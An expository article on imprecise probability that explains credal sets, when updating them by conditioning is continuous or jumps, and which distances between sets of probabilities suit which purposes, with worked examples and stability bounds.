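# When updating a set of probabilities is discontinuous

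## Sets of probabilities and the question of stability

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that represents an agent's uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of a single one. Philosophers and statisticians call this set a credal set. Engineers, economists and computer scientists also use such models, usually because they cannot tell from the evidence which distribution is right and do not want to base their conclusions on a guess.

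When evidence arrives, the agent updates the whole set, usually by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. For a single distribution under which the observation is possible, this update is continuous, meaning that the change in the result can be made as small as one likes by making the change in the starting probabilities small enough. For sets, continuity can fail. Two agents can start with sets that differ by too little to measure, observe the same event, and end with sets that support opposite decisions.

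### Why hold a set

A bag contains 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, models the draw of one marble by the set of all distributions with probability 0.3 for red, *a* for blue and 0.7 − *a* for yellow, where *a* ranges from 0 to 0.7. An agent restricted to one distribution must choose a value of *a*. Symmetry suggests 0.35, which commits the agent to blue being more likely than red, even though the bag may contain no blue marbles.

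Most people would rather win a dollar on red than on blue, and most would also rather win it on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colors, the first preference requires *r* > *b*, while the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and hence *b* > *r*. No probability distribution satisfies both. Daniel Ellsberg published essentially this puzzle in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites some later experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers had supposed.

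A coin of unknown bias raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent assigns heads probability 1/2 for lack of a better estimate and treats the tosses as independent. The agent must then be more than 99.9 per cent sure of seeing between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in a million tosses. Halpern credits this point to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Somebody who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for such confidence. An agent who instead uses the set containing every bias from 0 to 1 is not committed to it.

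Sets of probabilities also arise when experts disagree. A common remedy is to average the experts' distributions, but the average can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert assigns each of two events probability 1/3, another assigns each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Under the average, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence would require.

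Robust Bayesian statistics interprets the set more modestly. The analyst supposes that one distribution is right but cannot identify it, and so works with all the candidates. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda distinguishes two sources of imprecision: indeterminacy, which arises when information is missing or in conflict, and incompleteness, which arises when the agent cannot state an opinion to arbitrary precision. Incompleteness matters for stability because it makes the stated edges of the set approximate from the start.

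### The set and its bounds

A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that it contains the limits of its own sequences; convex means that with any two distributions it contains every weighted average of them. A payoff *X* attaches a number to each outcome. Its *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value of *X* over the credal set *C*, and its *upper expectation* is the largest:

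$$\underline{E}(X)=\min_{P\in C}E_P(X),\qquad \overline{E}(X)=\max_{P\in C}E_P(X).$$

If *X* pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, these numbers are the event's *lower* and *upper probability*. For the bag above, red has lower and upper probability 0.3, while blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 0.7. Much of the literature calls the lower expectation a "lower prevision" and interprets it as a price, roughly the most the agent would pay for *X*.

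If credal sets must be convex, the smallest one that contains both experts' distributions also contains their average, with its spurious dependence. Miranda points out that adding averages doesn't change any lower or upper expectation, so an agent who acts only on those numbers loses nothing. The added averages are a problem, though, for an agent who wants to keep the judgement of independence.

Halpern states a theorem for finitely many outcomes that two credal sets have the same lower expectations for all payoffs exactly when they have the same closed convex hull. The lower expectations therefore determine a closed convex credal set completely. With three outcomes, the possible distributions fill a triangle. Each payoff defines a family of parallel lines across the triangle, and its lower expectation marks the line at which the set begins. The lines for all payoffs together bound the set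 from every direction, which leaves only one possible closed convex shape. Lower probabilities of events supply only lines parallel to the triangle's three sides, so they may enclose a larger shape.

Halpern gives a case where they do. In bag A, at most half of the marbles are blue and at most half are yellow. Bag B contains equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles. Nothing else is known about either bag.

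| Quantity | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of blue | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Probability of yellow | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Probability of red | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Expectation of a bet paying 1 on blue, −1 on yellow | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of blue once red is ruled out | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The bounds for the remaining events follow by subtraction from 1, so the two bags have the same bounds for every event. Their bounds for the bet differ. (Halpern's text prints −1 and 1 for bag A, but neither colour can exceed one half.) Their bounds also differ after an observation, as the last row shows, so an agent who stored only the event probabilities could not work out the update. The theory therefore takes expectations as basic.

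### Operations on a set

*Conditioning* replaces each distribution in the set with its Bayesian update on the observed event *B*, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). In the first bag, learning that the marble is not red changes the probability of blue from *a* to *a*/0.7. The formula is undefined when P(B) = 0, and the natural and regular extensions are competing ways to proceed when that happens for some members of the set. The case for conditioning as the only reasonable rule is also weaker for sets than for single distributions. For single distributions, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proved that conditioning is the only rule that meets two requirements: the observed event must end with probability 1, and describing the outcomes more finely must make no difference. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give seven rules for updating sets that all meet both requirements,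 including one that keeps only the distributions under which the observation was most probable. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, conclude that no single operation should be called "the" update, and they treat the continuity of any given rule as something to establish separately.

*Intersection* combines two sets by keeping the distributions that belong to both. If one informant puts the number of blue marbles between 0 and 40 and another puts it between 30 and 70, the intersection is 30 to 40. An agent who builds a credal set from separate judgements also uses intersection, because each stated bound excludes the distributions that violate it and the credal set contains those that remain. If none remain, the judgements contradict one another and there is no credal set.

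A function *f* on the outcomes turns each distribution P in the set into a distribution on the new outcomes, which gives an event *A* the probability P(f⁻¹(A)), the old probability of all the outcomes that *f* sends into *A*. The *pushforward* of the set is the set of these new distributions. For example, if *f* maps each outcome to "red" or "not red", every distribution for the first bag becomes the same one, with probability 0.3 for "red" and 0.7 for "not red". The *pullback* of a set of distributions on the new outcomes contains every distribution on the original outcomes whose pushforward belongs to that set. In the example, the pullback of the single red/not-red distribution is the original family.

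### Deciding with a set

The *maximin rule*, also called Gamma-maximin, selects the option with the highest lower expectation. In the first bag, a one-dollar bet has lower expectation 0.3 on red, 0 on blue, 0.7 on "blue or yellow" and 0.3 on "red or yellow". The rule therefore ranks red above blue and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow", the pair of preferences that no single distribution can produce. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from postulates similar to those Leonard Savage had used for expected utility.

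Maximin depends only on the worst case, and Halpern describes an agent who follows it as very pessimistic. One alternative ranks one option above another only if the first option's expectation is at least as high under every distribution in the set, which often leaves two options unranked. Maximin ranks every pair, which makes it a natural test of stability because one can always tell whether a change in the set has changed the choice.

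### Continuity and its weaker relatives

Let *F* be an operation that turns one credal set into another, and let *d* be a distance between sets. Several distances are in use, and the verdict on *F* can depend on which one the analyst picks. The operation is *continuous* at *C* if every set close enough to *C* has a result as close as one likes to F(C):

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there is } \delta>0 \text{ such that } d(C,C')<\delta \text{ implies } d(F(C),F(C'))<\varepsilon.$$

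Continuity comes with no rate. The *Lipschitz constant* supplies one. It is the smallest number *L*, if there is any, for which

$$d(F(C),F(C'))\le L\,d(C,C')\quad\text{for all } C \text{ and } C'.$$

With *L* = 5, an error of 0.01 in the set becomes an error of at most 0.05 in the result.

*Upper semicontinuity* is half of continuity. Sets near *C* must have results that lie almost inside F(C), though F(C) may itself contain members far from all those results:

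$$\text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there is } \delta>0 \text{ such that } d(C,C')<\delta \text{ implies } F(C')\subseteq F(C)^{\varepsilon},$$

where the superscript adds everything within ε of F(C). The result can suddenly grow at a limit but cannot suddenly shrink. Maximin choice behaves this way. Offer an agent either a sure 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 on red. While the lower probability of red is below 0.3, the sure payment is the only best option; above 0.3, the bet is. At exactly 0.3 both are best, and the set of best options has grown from one member to two.

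### Jumps, sensitivity and widening

A *jump* is a failure of continuity in which the effect stays large however small the perturbation. In Halpern's example, a coin has either two tails or two heads, and the first toss lands heads. That rules out the two-tailed coin, so the probability of heads on the second toss is 1. If the two candidates instead have a probability of heads of 0.005 and 0.995, the first toss rules out neither, and the lower probability of heads on the second toss is 0.005. As the candidates approach the two-tailed and two-headed coins, this lower probability goes to 0, yet at the limit it is 1. Making the set convex by including all averages of the two candidates does not remove the jump.

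*High sensitivity* is a large but finite magnification, and even a single distribution can exhibit it. Suppose red has probability 0.999 and blue and yellow have 0.0005 each. If the marble turns out not to be red, the probability of blue becomes 1/2. Moving 0.0004 from yellow to blue beforehand raises that updated probability to 0.9, a change a thousand times as large as the amount moved. Moving a hundredth as much raises it only to 0.504. The effect shrinks to zero as the perturbation does, which doesn't happen at a discontinuity.

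*Widening* compares the credal set before an observation with the credal set after it, whereas jumps and sensitivity concern what two neighbouring starting sets turn into. Suppose the first bag holds between 10 and 60 blue marbles. The probability of blue lies between 0.1 and 0.6. After learning that the marble is not red, it lies between 1/7 and 6/7, so the width of the interval has grown from 0.5 to about 0.71. But a small change to the starting set still has a small effect. Raising the minimum from 10 marbles to 11 raises the lower probability by 0.01 before the observation and by about 0.014 after it. Even dilation, where the interval widens whichever observation arrives, does not by itself imply a discontinuity. A narrow result does not rule one out either, since the coin's jump occurred at the point where the updated probability was exactly 1.

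### Bounds are never exact

Advocates of credal sets often present them as the robust alternative to a single prior distribution. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is the standard treatment, held that conclusions from an imprecise model are automatically robust because they rest on no arbitrary assumptions. In *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, Cattaneo (2013) replies that some arbitrariness always remains because someone must choose the set. Even a set representing complete ignorance is a choice, because where it is reasonable, a slightly more informative one probably is too.

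His example concerns a quantity *X* that equals 1, 2 or 3. The agent's only judgement is a lower expectation for *X*, and the agent then learns that *X* is not 2. A lower expectation of 2.01 stays at 2.01 after the update, but one of 1.99 falls to 1. The drop occurs because a lower expectation of 1.99 allows a distribution with probability 0.99 on 2 and 0.01 on 1, which makes *X* certain to be 1 once 2 is ruled out. A lower expectation of 2.01 requires the probability of 3 to exceed that of 1 by at least 0.01, and ruling out 2 cannot shrink that gap. Under maximin, an agent offered a sure 1.5 in exchange for *X* would refuse if the original lower expectation was 2.01 and accept if it was 1.99.

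Cattaneo concedes that the example is artificial. In a later paper, *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo finds the same kind of discontinuity in a standard model for repeated yes-or-no trials and calls the conditions that produce it very common.

When the answer is highly sensitive to the bounds, each extra digit of accuracy in the bounds makes the answer somewhat more accurate. At a jump, extra accuracy helps only if the agent can establish on which side of the critical value the bound belongs. Somebody who says that *X* is worth "about 2" has not distinguished 1.99 from 2.01 and may have no evidence for doing so, in which case what they know does not support a decision that depends on the difference.

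## Choosing a distance between two sets of probabilities

The bounds 1.99 and 2.01 are close as numbers, but whether the corresponding credal sets are close depends on how the distance between two distributions is measured. Several measures exist, and they can give completely different results. Until the analyst picks one, "a small change in the set" and the claim that an update is continuous have no definite meaning.

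Suppose two engineers are inspecting a pipe. One is certain that it leaks 0 litres an hour, and the other that it leaks 1/*n* litres an hour, for some large *n*. They nearly agree if they care about the cost of the lost water, but they disagree completely if they care about whether the pipe leaks at all.

### Distances between single distributions

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference that two distributions give to the probability of any event:

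$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if none is largest. With finitely many outcomes, this distance is also the amount of probability one would have to move to turn *P* into *Q*. For the two engineers, the distance is 1, the maximum, however large *n* becomes, because one of them gives the event "the leak is exactly 0" probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0.

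The *Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance* looks only at payoffs that change slowly between nearby outcomes:

$$d_{KR}(P,Q)=\sup_{f}|E_P(f)-E_Q(f)|,$$

where *f* ranges over payoffs that stay between −1 and 1 and never differ between two outcomes by more than the distance between those outcomes. No such payoff can differ by more than 1/*n* between a leak of 0 and a leak of 1/*n*, and some differ by exactly that, so the engineers are 1/*n* apart. As *n* grows, the distance goes to zero.

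Total variation has the same form. If *f* ranges over all payoffs between −1 and 1, however abruptly they change, the largest gap in expectation is twice the total variation distance. Statisticians call distances of this form integral probability metrics. Adding payoffs to the class makes the distance stricter, because the largest gap can grow but not shrink.

Convergence in the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance means *weak convergence*, in which the expectation of every bounded continuous payoff converges. Estimates from data often converge only in this sense. Suppose an analyst estimates a continuous distribution from a million measurements by giving each measured value a probability of one millionth. The true distribution gives that finite list of values probability 0, so the total variation distance between the estimate and the truth is 1, and more data will never reduce it. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein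 distance between them shrinks toward 0 as measurements accumulate. However, fewer operations are continuous under this distance than under total variation, and conditioning can be discontinuous even for a single distribution.

The bound on payoffs matters when outcomes can be very far apart. Without it, the formula gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if one distribution puts all its probability on 0 and another puts 1/*n* on *n*² and the rest on 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is *n*, while the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance is at most 2/*n*. The two distances are equal if no two outcomes are more than 2 apart.

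With finitely many outcomes, the choice of distance can change the Lipschitz constant of an operation but not whether the operation is continuous. On an infinite space it can change both. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), which measures the spread of credal sets over classification labels, notes that Wasserstein-1 gives less weight to disagreement between nearby labels than between distant ones. If the labels are tumour grades 1, 2 and 3, moving a probability of 0.1 from grade 1 to grade 2 gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1, and moving it from grade 1 to grade 3 gives 0.2. Total variation gives 0.1 for both. For these three grades, the Wasserstein-1 distance always lies between one and two times the total variation distance, so one goes to zero exactly when the other does. Similar bounds hold on any finite space.

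### From distributions to sets

The *Hausdorff distance* extends any of these distances to sets:

$$d_H(C,C')=\max\Big\{\sup_{P\in C}\,\inf_{P'\in C'}d(P,P'),\ \ \sup_{P'\in C'}\,\inf_{P\in C}d(P,P')\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between *C* and *C'* is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Both directions matter because the distance in one direction can be 0 even when the sets differ. With three outcomes, for example, the uniform distribution is at distance 0 from the vacuous set, which contains every distribution. In the other direction, a distribution in the vacuous set that is certain of one outcome is 2/3 away from uniform in total variation.

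In Cattaneo's example, the quantity *X* equals 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, so its expectation is 2 + *p*₃ − *p*₁. A lower expectation of 1.99 corresponds to the set *C* on which *p*₃ − *p*₁ is at least −0.01. A lower expectation of 2.01 corresponds to the smaller set *C'* on which it is at least 0.01. Every member of *C'* also belongs to *C*, so the distance between the sets depends only on how far members of *C* are from *C'*.

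One member of *C* has probability 0.01 on 1 and 0.99 on 2. Moving the 0.01 from 1 to 3 raises *p*₃ − *p*₁ by 0.02, which is just enough to reach *C'*. No smaller amount would do, since moving an amount *m* raises the difference by at most 2*m*. No other member of *C* is farther from *C'*, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.01 in total variation. In the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance it is 0.02, because the 0.01 moves a distance of 2.

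After the agent learns that *X* is not 2, the same member of *C* assigns probability 1 to *X* being 1, while every member of *C'* assigns probability at least 0.505 to *X* being 3.

| Hausdorff distance between the two sets | Total variation | Kantorovich-Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After learning that *X* is not 2 | 0.505 | 1.01 |

As the two original bounds approach 2 from either side, the distances in the first row go to 0, but those in the second row go only to 0.5 and 1. Updating is therefore discontinuous under either distance.

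### Distance as a gap in lower expectations

Searching two sets for their most isolated members is laborious when there are many outcomes. Cattaneo proves that the lower expectations already contain the answer. His metric on distributions, *d*, is twice total variation, and his theorem states that for the credal sets *C* and *C'*

$$d_H(C,C')=\sup_{-1\le X\le 1}\big|\underline{E}_C(X)-\underline{E}_{C'}(X)\big|.$$

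If two sets of probabilities are within 0.01 of each other in total variation, their lower expectations for any payoff between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.01.

One direction of the proof is short. If every member of each set is within *r* of some member of the other, then the member with the lowest expectation in one set has a neighbour in the other whose expectation is at most *r* higher. The lower expectations of the two sets therefore differ by at most *r*.

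The other direction is harder. Suppose some *P'* in *C'* lies at distance *r* from *C*. Then for every *P* in *C*, some payoff has a higher expectation under *P* than under *P'*, by *r* or by as close to *r* as one likes. But that payoff may depend on *P*, and a gap in lower expectations requires a single payoff whose expectation is higher under every member of *C* than under *P'*. Cattaneo obtains it from a minimax theorem, which states conditions under which the order of two opposing choices makes no difference. Here *P* is chosen to make the gap small and the payoff to make it large. Since *C* is convex and compact (in a suitable weak sense when there are infinitely many outcomes) and expectations are linear, the payoff can be chosen first. Its expectation is then about *r* higher under every member of *C* than under *P'*, so its lower expectation over *C* exceeds the one over *C'* by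 at least that much.

Halpern's two bags of marbles illustrate the theorem. At most half of bag A is blue and at most half is yellow, whereas bag B has equal numbers of blue and yellow. The member of A farthest from B is half red and half blue. The member of B closest to it is half red, a quarter blue and a quarter yellow, which is 1/4 away in total variation and hence 1/2 away in Cattaneo's metric. A bet that pays 1 on blue and −1 on yellow reveals this gap, because its lower expectation is −0.5 for A and 0 for B. Comparing event probabilities is enough for single distributions, but it doesn't reveal the gap here because both bags have the same upper and lower probabilities for every event. Cattaneo warns that this breaks the link with total variation.

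The theorem also depends on convexity. Adding averages of a set's members to the set doesn't change its lower expectations, but the new set can be some Hausdorff distance from the original. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 1/3 and another gives it 2/3. Their equal-weight average gives heads 1/2, which is 1/6 from both in total variation, so adding it produces a set at Hausdorff distance 1/6 from the original.

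*Affinity and Continuity of Credal Set Operator* (Kroupa, 2009) shows that, with finitely many outcomes, credal sets converge if and only if the lower expectation of each payoff converges, even if the lower expectations don't converge at a common rate. The translation between lower expectations and credal sets is therefore continuous in both directions, and it doesn't matter which of the usual norms is used to measure distance on the finite space.

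Kroupa uses this to justify approximation. A *simple polytope* is a flat-sided body in which the same number of faces meet at every corner, like a cube but unlike an Egyptian pyramid. Such polytopes can approximate any credal set on a finite space as closely as desired, and their lower expectations then approximate those of the original. The general argument proves that a suitable sequence of polytopes exists but doesn't give an algorithm for finding one. Even with a good approximation, a later calculation can still jump. The sets with bounds 1.99 and 2.01 are both polytopes, and each approximates the other to within 0.01.

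Caprio and colleagues extend both results to compact infinite outcome spaces, such as a closed interval, using a distance that captures weak convergence. The Wasserstein-1 Hausdorff distance between two credal sets equals the largest gap between their upper expectations over payoffs that differ between any two outcomes by at most the distance between those outcomes. Lower expectations give the same distance, because reversing the sign of a payoff exchanges upper and lower expectations. Credal sets converge in this distance exactly when the upper expectation of every continuous payoff converges.

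### When every expectation converges but the sets do not

This equivalence can fail for the richer sets used in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision under this kind of uncertainty. An *infradistribution* is a set of pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* assigns weights to outcomes like a probability distribution, but the weights need not sum to 1, and *b* is a payoff of at least 0 from outcomes already ruled out. The value of a payoff *f* is the minimum of *m*(*f*) + *b* over the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case where the weights in each *m* sum to 1 and the smallest *b* paired with each *m* is 0.

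The distance between two infradistributions with values *h* and *h'* is

$$d(h,h')=\sup_f\frac{|h(f)-h'(f)|}{\max(1,\ \mathrm{Lip}(f),\ \|f\|)},$$

where Lip(*f*) is the fastest rate at which *f* changes between outcomes and ‖*f*‖ is its largest absolute value. The supremum runs over bounded payoffs for which that rate is finite. For single distributions this is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance. For infradistributions in general it is at least the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of pairs and at most twice that distance, so an analyst can establish convergence by whichever route is easier.

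The formula depends on how one measures distance between outcomes, but the convergent sequences of infradistributions do not. An inspector who records leaks in gallons instead of litres will get different numbers, as will one who treats all leaks that differ by more than a litre as equally far apart, but the same sequences will converge in both cases. This holds for every complete metric on the outcomes that has the same convergent sequences of outcomes. A metric is complete if every sequence whose members draw ever closer together has a limit. Whether an operation is continuous therefore does not depend on the unit of measurement, although its Lipschitz constant may.

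If a sequence of infradistributions converges in this distance, the value of every bounded continuous payoff converges too. The converse is false, even when there is only one outcome. In that case, a payoff is a number *c*. Let the *n*th infradistribution contain the pair with weight 1 and *b* = 0, the pair with weight 1/2 and *b* = *n*/2, and whatever else the definition requires to complete the set. Its value for *c* is the smaller of *c* and (*c* + *n*)/2. This equals *c* once *n* exceeds *c*, so every payoff eventually has the value it would have under the ordinary distribution on that outcome. But for payoffs much larger than *n*, the value is about *c*/2, and the distance from the ordinary distribution is 1/2 for every *n*.

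This failure occurs because the component *b* grows without limit along the sequence. The result of Caprio and colleagues rules it out for ordinary credal sets on a compact outcome space. In the wider theory, checking convergence one payoff at a time is not enough to show that the sets converge.

### Comparing event probabilities alone

Many models of uncertainty supply only lower probabilities of events. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define distances for such models. They replace the expectation of a payoff *X* with its *Choquet integral*, which builds a value from the lower probabilities that *X* reaches each threshold *t*:

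$$\min X+\int_{\min X}^{\max X}\underline{P}(X\ge t)\,dt.$$

The distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the Choquet integrals for their lower probabilities, over a chosen class of payoffs. If the class consists of bets on events, this is the *lower total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two sets' lower probabilities for any event. If the class consists of bounded, slowly changing payoffs, it is the *lower Dudley metric*. According to Chau and colleagues, convergence in this metric is equivalent to convergence of the Choquet integral for every bounded continuous payoff, a counterpart of weak convergence.

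The Choquet integral is never higher than the lower expectation, but it can be lower. The bet on blue against yellow always pays at least −1. It pays at least 0 if the marble is not yellow, which has lower probability 0.5, and it pays 1 if the marble is blue, which has lower probability 0. The integral is −1 + 0.5 + 0 = −0.5 for both bags, which is the correct lower expectation for bag A but too low for bag B. Every distance in this family between the two bags is therefore 0.

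Chau and colleagues state that the integral equals the lower expectation whenever the lower probability is *2-monotone*, which means that

$$\underline{P}(A\cup B)+\underline{P}(A\cap B)\ge\underline{P}(A)+\underline{P}(B)$$

for all events *A* and *B*. Bag B shows that this needs a further condition, since its lower probability is 2-monotone and the equality still fails. The credal set must also contain every distribution that respects the event bounds, as bag A's does. When both conditions hold for two sets, the lower total variation distance equals their Hausdorff distance in total variation, because each lower expectation is then an average of lower probabilities and cannot differ by more than they do.

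A common model in robust statistics meets both conditions. The analyst has a best guess *P* but allows that a fraction ε of the probability may follow any distribution. The lower expectation of *X* is then (1 − ε)E_P(*X*) + ε min *X*. If two analysts both use ε = 0.1 and their best guesses are 0.2 apart in total variation, the terms with min *X* cancel and their credal sets are 0.18 apart. Comparing the sets only on events gives this full distance, but it can miss the whole difference between sets built from judgements about expectations or ratios, like bag B's equal numbers.

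### One-sided closeness

A computer usually represents a credal set by an approximation that contains it, and tightens the approximation as the computation runs. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) build their theory around this process in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*. They order compact credal sets by reverse inclusion, so a smaller set counts as more informative. An operation is *Scott-continuous* if a more informative input never gives a less informative result, and if the results for a sequence of sets that narrows to a limit also narrow to the result at that limit.

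For operations on compact sets, this amounts to being upper semicontinuous and preserving inclusion. A set is near *C* if it lies inside a slight enlargement of *C*, however small the set is. Every credal set is therefore near the vacuous set, but the vacuous set is not near any much smaller set.

The leaking pipe is an example of what this relaxation permits. Edalat and colleagues describe an event by two regions of outcomes, one where it definitely holds and one where it definitely fails. Both regions must be open, meaning that a small enough error in measuring an outcome cannot take it out of its region. The event's probability interval runs from the lower probability of the first region to 1 minus the lower probability of the second. For the event "the pipe leaks", the first region contains every positive amount of leakage. The second is empty, because an imperfect measurement can confirm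 a leak but can never rule one out.

The engineer who is certain of a leak of 1/*n* therefore assigns the event the interval [1, 1], and the engineer who is certain of 0 assigns it [0, 1]. The interval stays at [1, 1] as *n* grows, then widens to [0, 1] at the limit. This change is discontinuous in the Hausdorff distance, but Scott continuity allows it. Edalat and colleagues prove that the map from credal sets to such intervals is Scott-continuous. They extend the result to conditional probabilities when every distribution in the set assigns positive probability to the region where the evidence definitely holds.

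Such a guarantee is useful when the approximation contains the true set, because the computed interval then contains the true interval and approaches it as the approximation improves. The guarantee is much weaker if the approximation is only close to the true set. If the updated interval suddenly widens at the true set, a nearby set may give an interval that is far too narrow.

A number can also measure one-sided closeness. In *Complete Quasi-Metrics for Hyperspaces, Continuous Valuations, and Previsions*, Goubault-Larrecq (2017) develops versions of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance that are quasi-metrics, so the distance from *C* to *C'* need not equal the distance from *C'* to *C*. Either half of the Hausdorff formula, used alone, is asymmetric in the same way.

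The right distance depends on the outcomes, how the analyst obtained the set, and what the agent will do with it. The distances below do not account for when information arrives, which matters to an agent who decides in stages.

| Distance or notion of closeness | What it treats as close | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff with total variation | Sets whose members can be matched so that every event has nearly the same probability | Finite outcomes; questions about exact thresholds |
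| Hausdorff with Kantorovich-Rubinstein | Sets whose members match after most of the probability moves a short way | Measured or simulated quantities, where nearby outcomes have similar consequences |
| Hausdorff with Wasserstein-1 | The same, but rare outcomes count in proportion to how far away they are | Losses that grow with distance |
| Infradistribution distance | Sets whose values agree relative to the size and steepness of the payoff | Models that record payoff from outcomes already ruled out |
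| Lower total variation, lower Dudley | Models with similar lower probabilities for events, even if the credal sets differ | Models defined by event bounds alone |
| Scott continuity | Any set inside a slight enlargement of the other | Computation with approximations that contain the true set |

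## Conditioning when every distribution allows the observation

In Cattaneo's example, the update jumps because some distributions in the credal set give the observed event almost no probability. Suppose instead that the observed event *B* has a positive lower probability, such as 0.1. Every distribution in the set then gives *B* a probability of at least 0.1, so Bayes' rule never divides by a number close to zero. Cattaneo proves that conditioning is continuous in total variation at every credal set where the lower probability of *B* is positive.

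The proof begins with a single distribution *P*. Moving *P* by *d* in total variation changes P(*A* and *B*) and P(*B*) by at most *d* each, so their ratio, the posterior P(*A* | *B*), is continuous where P(*B*) is not zero. It is also *uniformly* continuous over all distributions that give *B* more than some fixed positive probability, so one δ in the definition of continuity works for all of them. Updating a set of these distributions is therefore continuous too. The updated set is still convex, because an average of two distributions updates to an average of their posteriors, with extra weight on whichever gave *B* the higher probability.

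### How far the posterior can move

A short calculation adds a rate. Let *P* and *Q* be two distributions at total variation distance *d*, both giving *B* positive probability. Pick any event *A*, write *q* for Q(*A* | *B*), and consider a bet on *A* at price *q* that is called off unless *B* happens. Its payoff *g* is 1 − *q* if *A* and *B* both happen, −*q* if *B* happens without *A*, and 0 if *B* does not happen. Under *Q* the price is fair, so the expectation of *g* is 0. Under *P* the expectation is P(*B*) times P(*A* | *B*) − *q*. Hence

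$$P(A\mid B)-Q(A\mid B)=\frac{E_P(g)-E_Q(g)}{P(B)}.$$

The highest and lowest values of *g* are at most 1 apart, so its two expectations differ by at most *d*. The same argument with *P* and *Q* exchanged puts Q(*B*) in the denominator. Both bounds hold, and the better one is

$$d_{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid B),Q(\cdot\mid B)\big)\le\frac{d}{\max\{P(B),Q(B)\}}.$$

Sprungk (2019) proved a bound twice as large in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*. Wang and Gorodetsky (2025) removed the factor of two in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, with a theorem that covers this case.

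For credal sets *C* and *C'* at Hausdorff distance *r*, applying the bound to each member of either set and its nearest counterpart in the other gives

$$d_H(C_B,C'_B)\le\frac{r}{\max\{\underline{P}_C(B),\underline{P}_{C'}(B)\}},$$

where the subscript *B* marks the updated sets and the denominator is the larger of the two lower probabilities of *B*. Both lower probabilities must be positive. If *r* is smaller than one of them, the other is positive automatically.

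No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose an alarm sounds either because gas is leaking or because a sensor is faulty. Two engineers agree that the probability of an alarm is at least 0.1. One rules out a faulty sensor, while the other allows a probability of up to 0.001 that a faulty sensor sets off the alarm. Their credal sets are 0.001 apart. When the alarm sounds, the first engineer is certain of a leak, and the second gives a faulty sensor a probability of up to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The posteriors are 0.01 apart, which equals the bound.

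Now suppose the engineers agree only that an alarm has probability at least 0.001. Their sets are still 0.001 apart, but this difference now changes a posterior probability by 1. The second set now includes a distribution under which every alarm comes from a faulty sensor, so after the alarm the second engineer's probability for a faulty sensor ranges from 0 to 1.

The bound can also help an analyst notice a nearby jump that a simple test would miss. In Cattaneo's example, if *X* has a lower expectation *x* above 2, the observation that *X* is not 2 has lower probability *x* − 2, so the bound allows a magnification of 10 at *x* = 2.1 and 100 at *x* = 2.01. The updated set contains exactly the distributions that give 3 a probability of at least (*x* − 1)/2. An analyst who raised *x* from 2.01 to 2.02 would therefore see the updated set move by only 0.005 and might conclude that the model was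 stable, although lowering *x* by 0.01 instead would reach the jump at *x* = 2. The lower probability of the observation, which is 0.01 at *x* = 2.01, is a better indicator of the danger.

### Many observations

Data often favour some outcomes over others without ruling any out. The *likelihood* *L* describes this: it is the probability, or probability density, of the data under each outcome. The derivation still works with *L* in place of the indicator of *B*, and Wang and Gorodetsky's constant is

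$$\frac{\sup L}{E_P(L)}.$$

The denominator, which statisticians call the evidence, is the average likelihood under the prior. For a sharp event *B*, *L* is 1 inside *B* and 0 outside, and the constant is again 1/P(*B*).

When data arrive in sequence, the constants multiply. Ten observed events that each have probability 1/2 given the earlier ones yield a constant of 1,024. With an initial error of 0.001, the resulting bound is too large to be useful. The constant is never less than 1, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, so it cannot explain why errors often shrink in practice as data accumulate. Wang and Gorodetsky derive separate conditions under which errors shrink.

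The sensitivity itself grows, not just the bound on it. Sprungk considers a prior spread over a continuum of parameter values and removes the probability from a tiny region around the true value. This change to the prior can be arbitrarily small in total variation. As data accumulate, the original posterior concentrates on the true value while the altered one concentrates elsewhere, so the distance between them approaches 1. This is compatible with the classical theorem that posteriors converge to the truth whatever the prior, because the theorem assumes the prior gives positive probability to every region around the truth.

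### Probability on the boundary of the event

All of this depends on measuring distance by total variation. Under a distance that captures weak convergence, conditioning can be discontinuous even for a single distribution and a quite likely observation.

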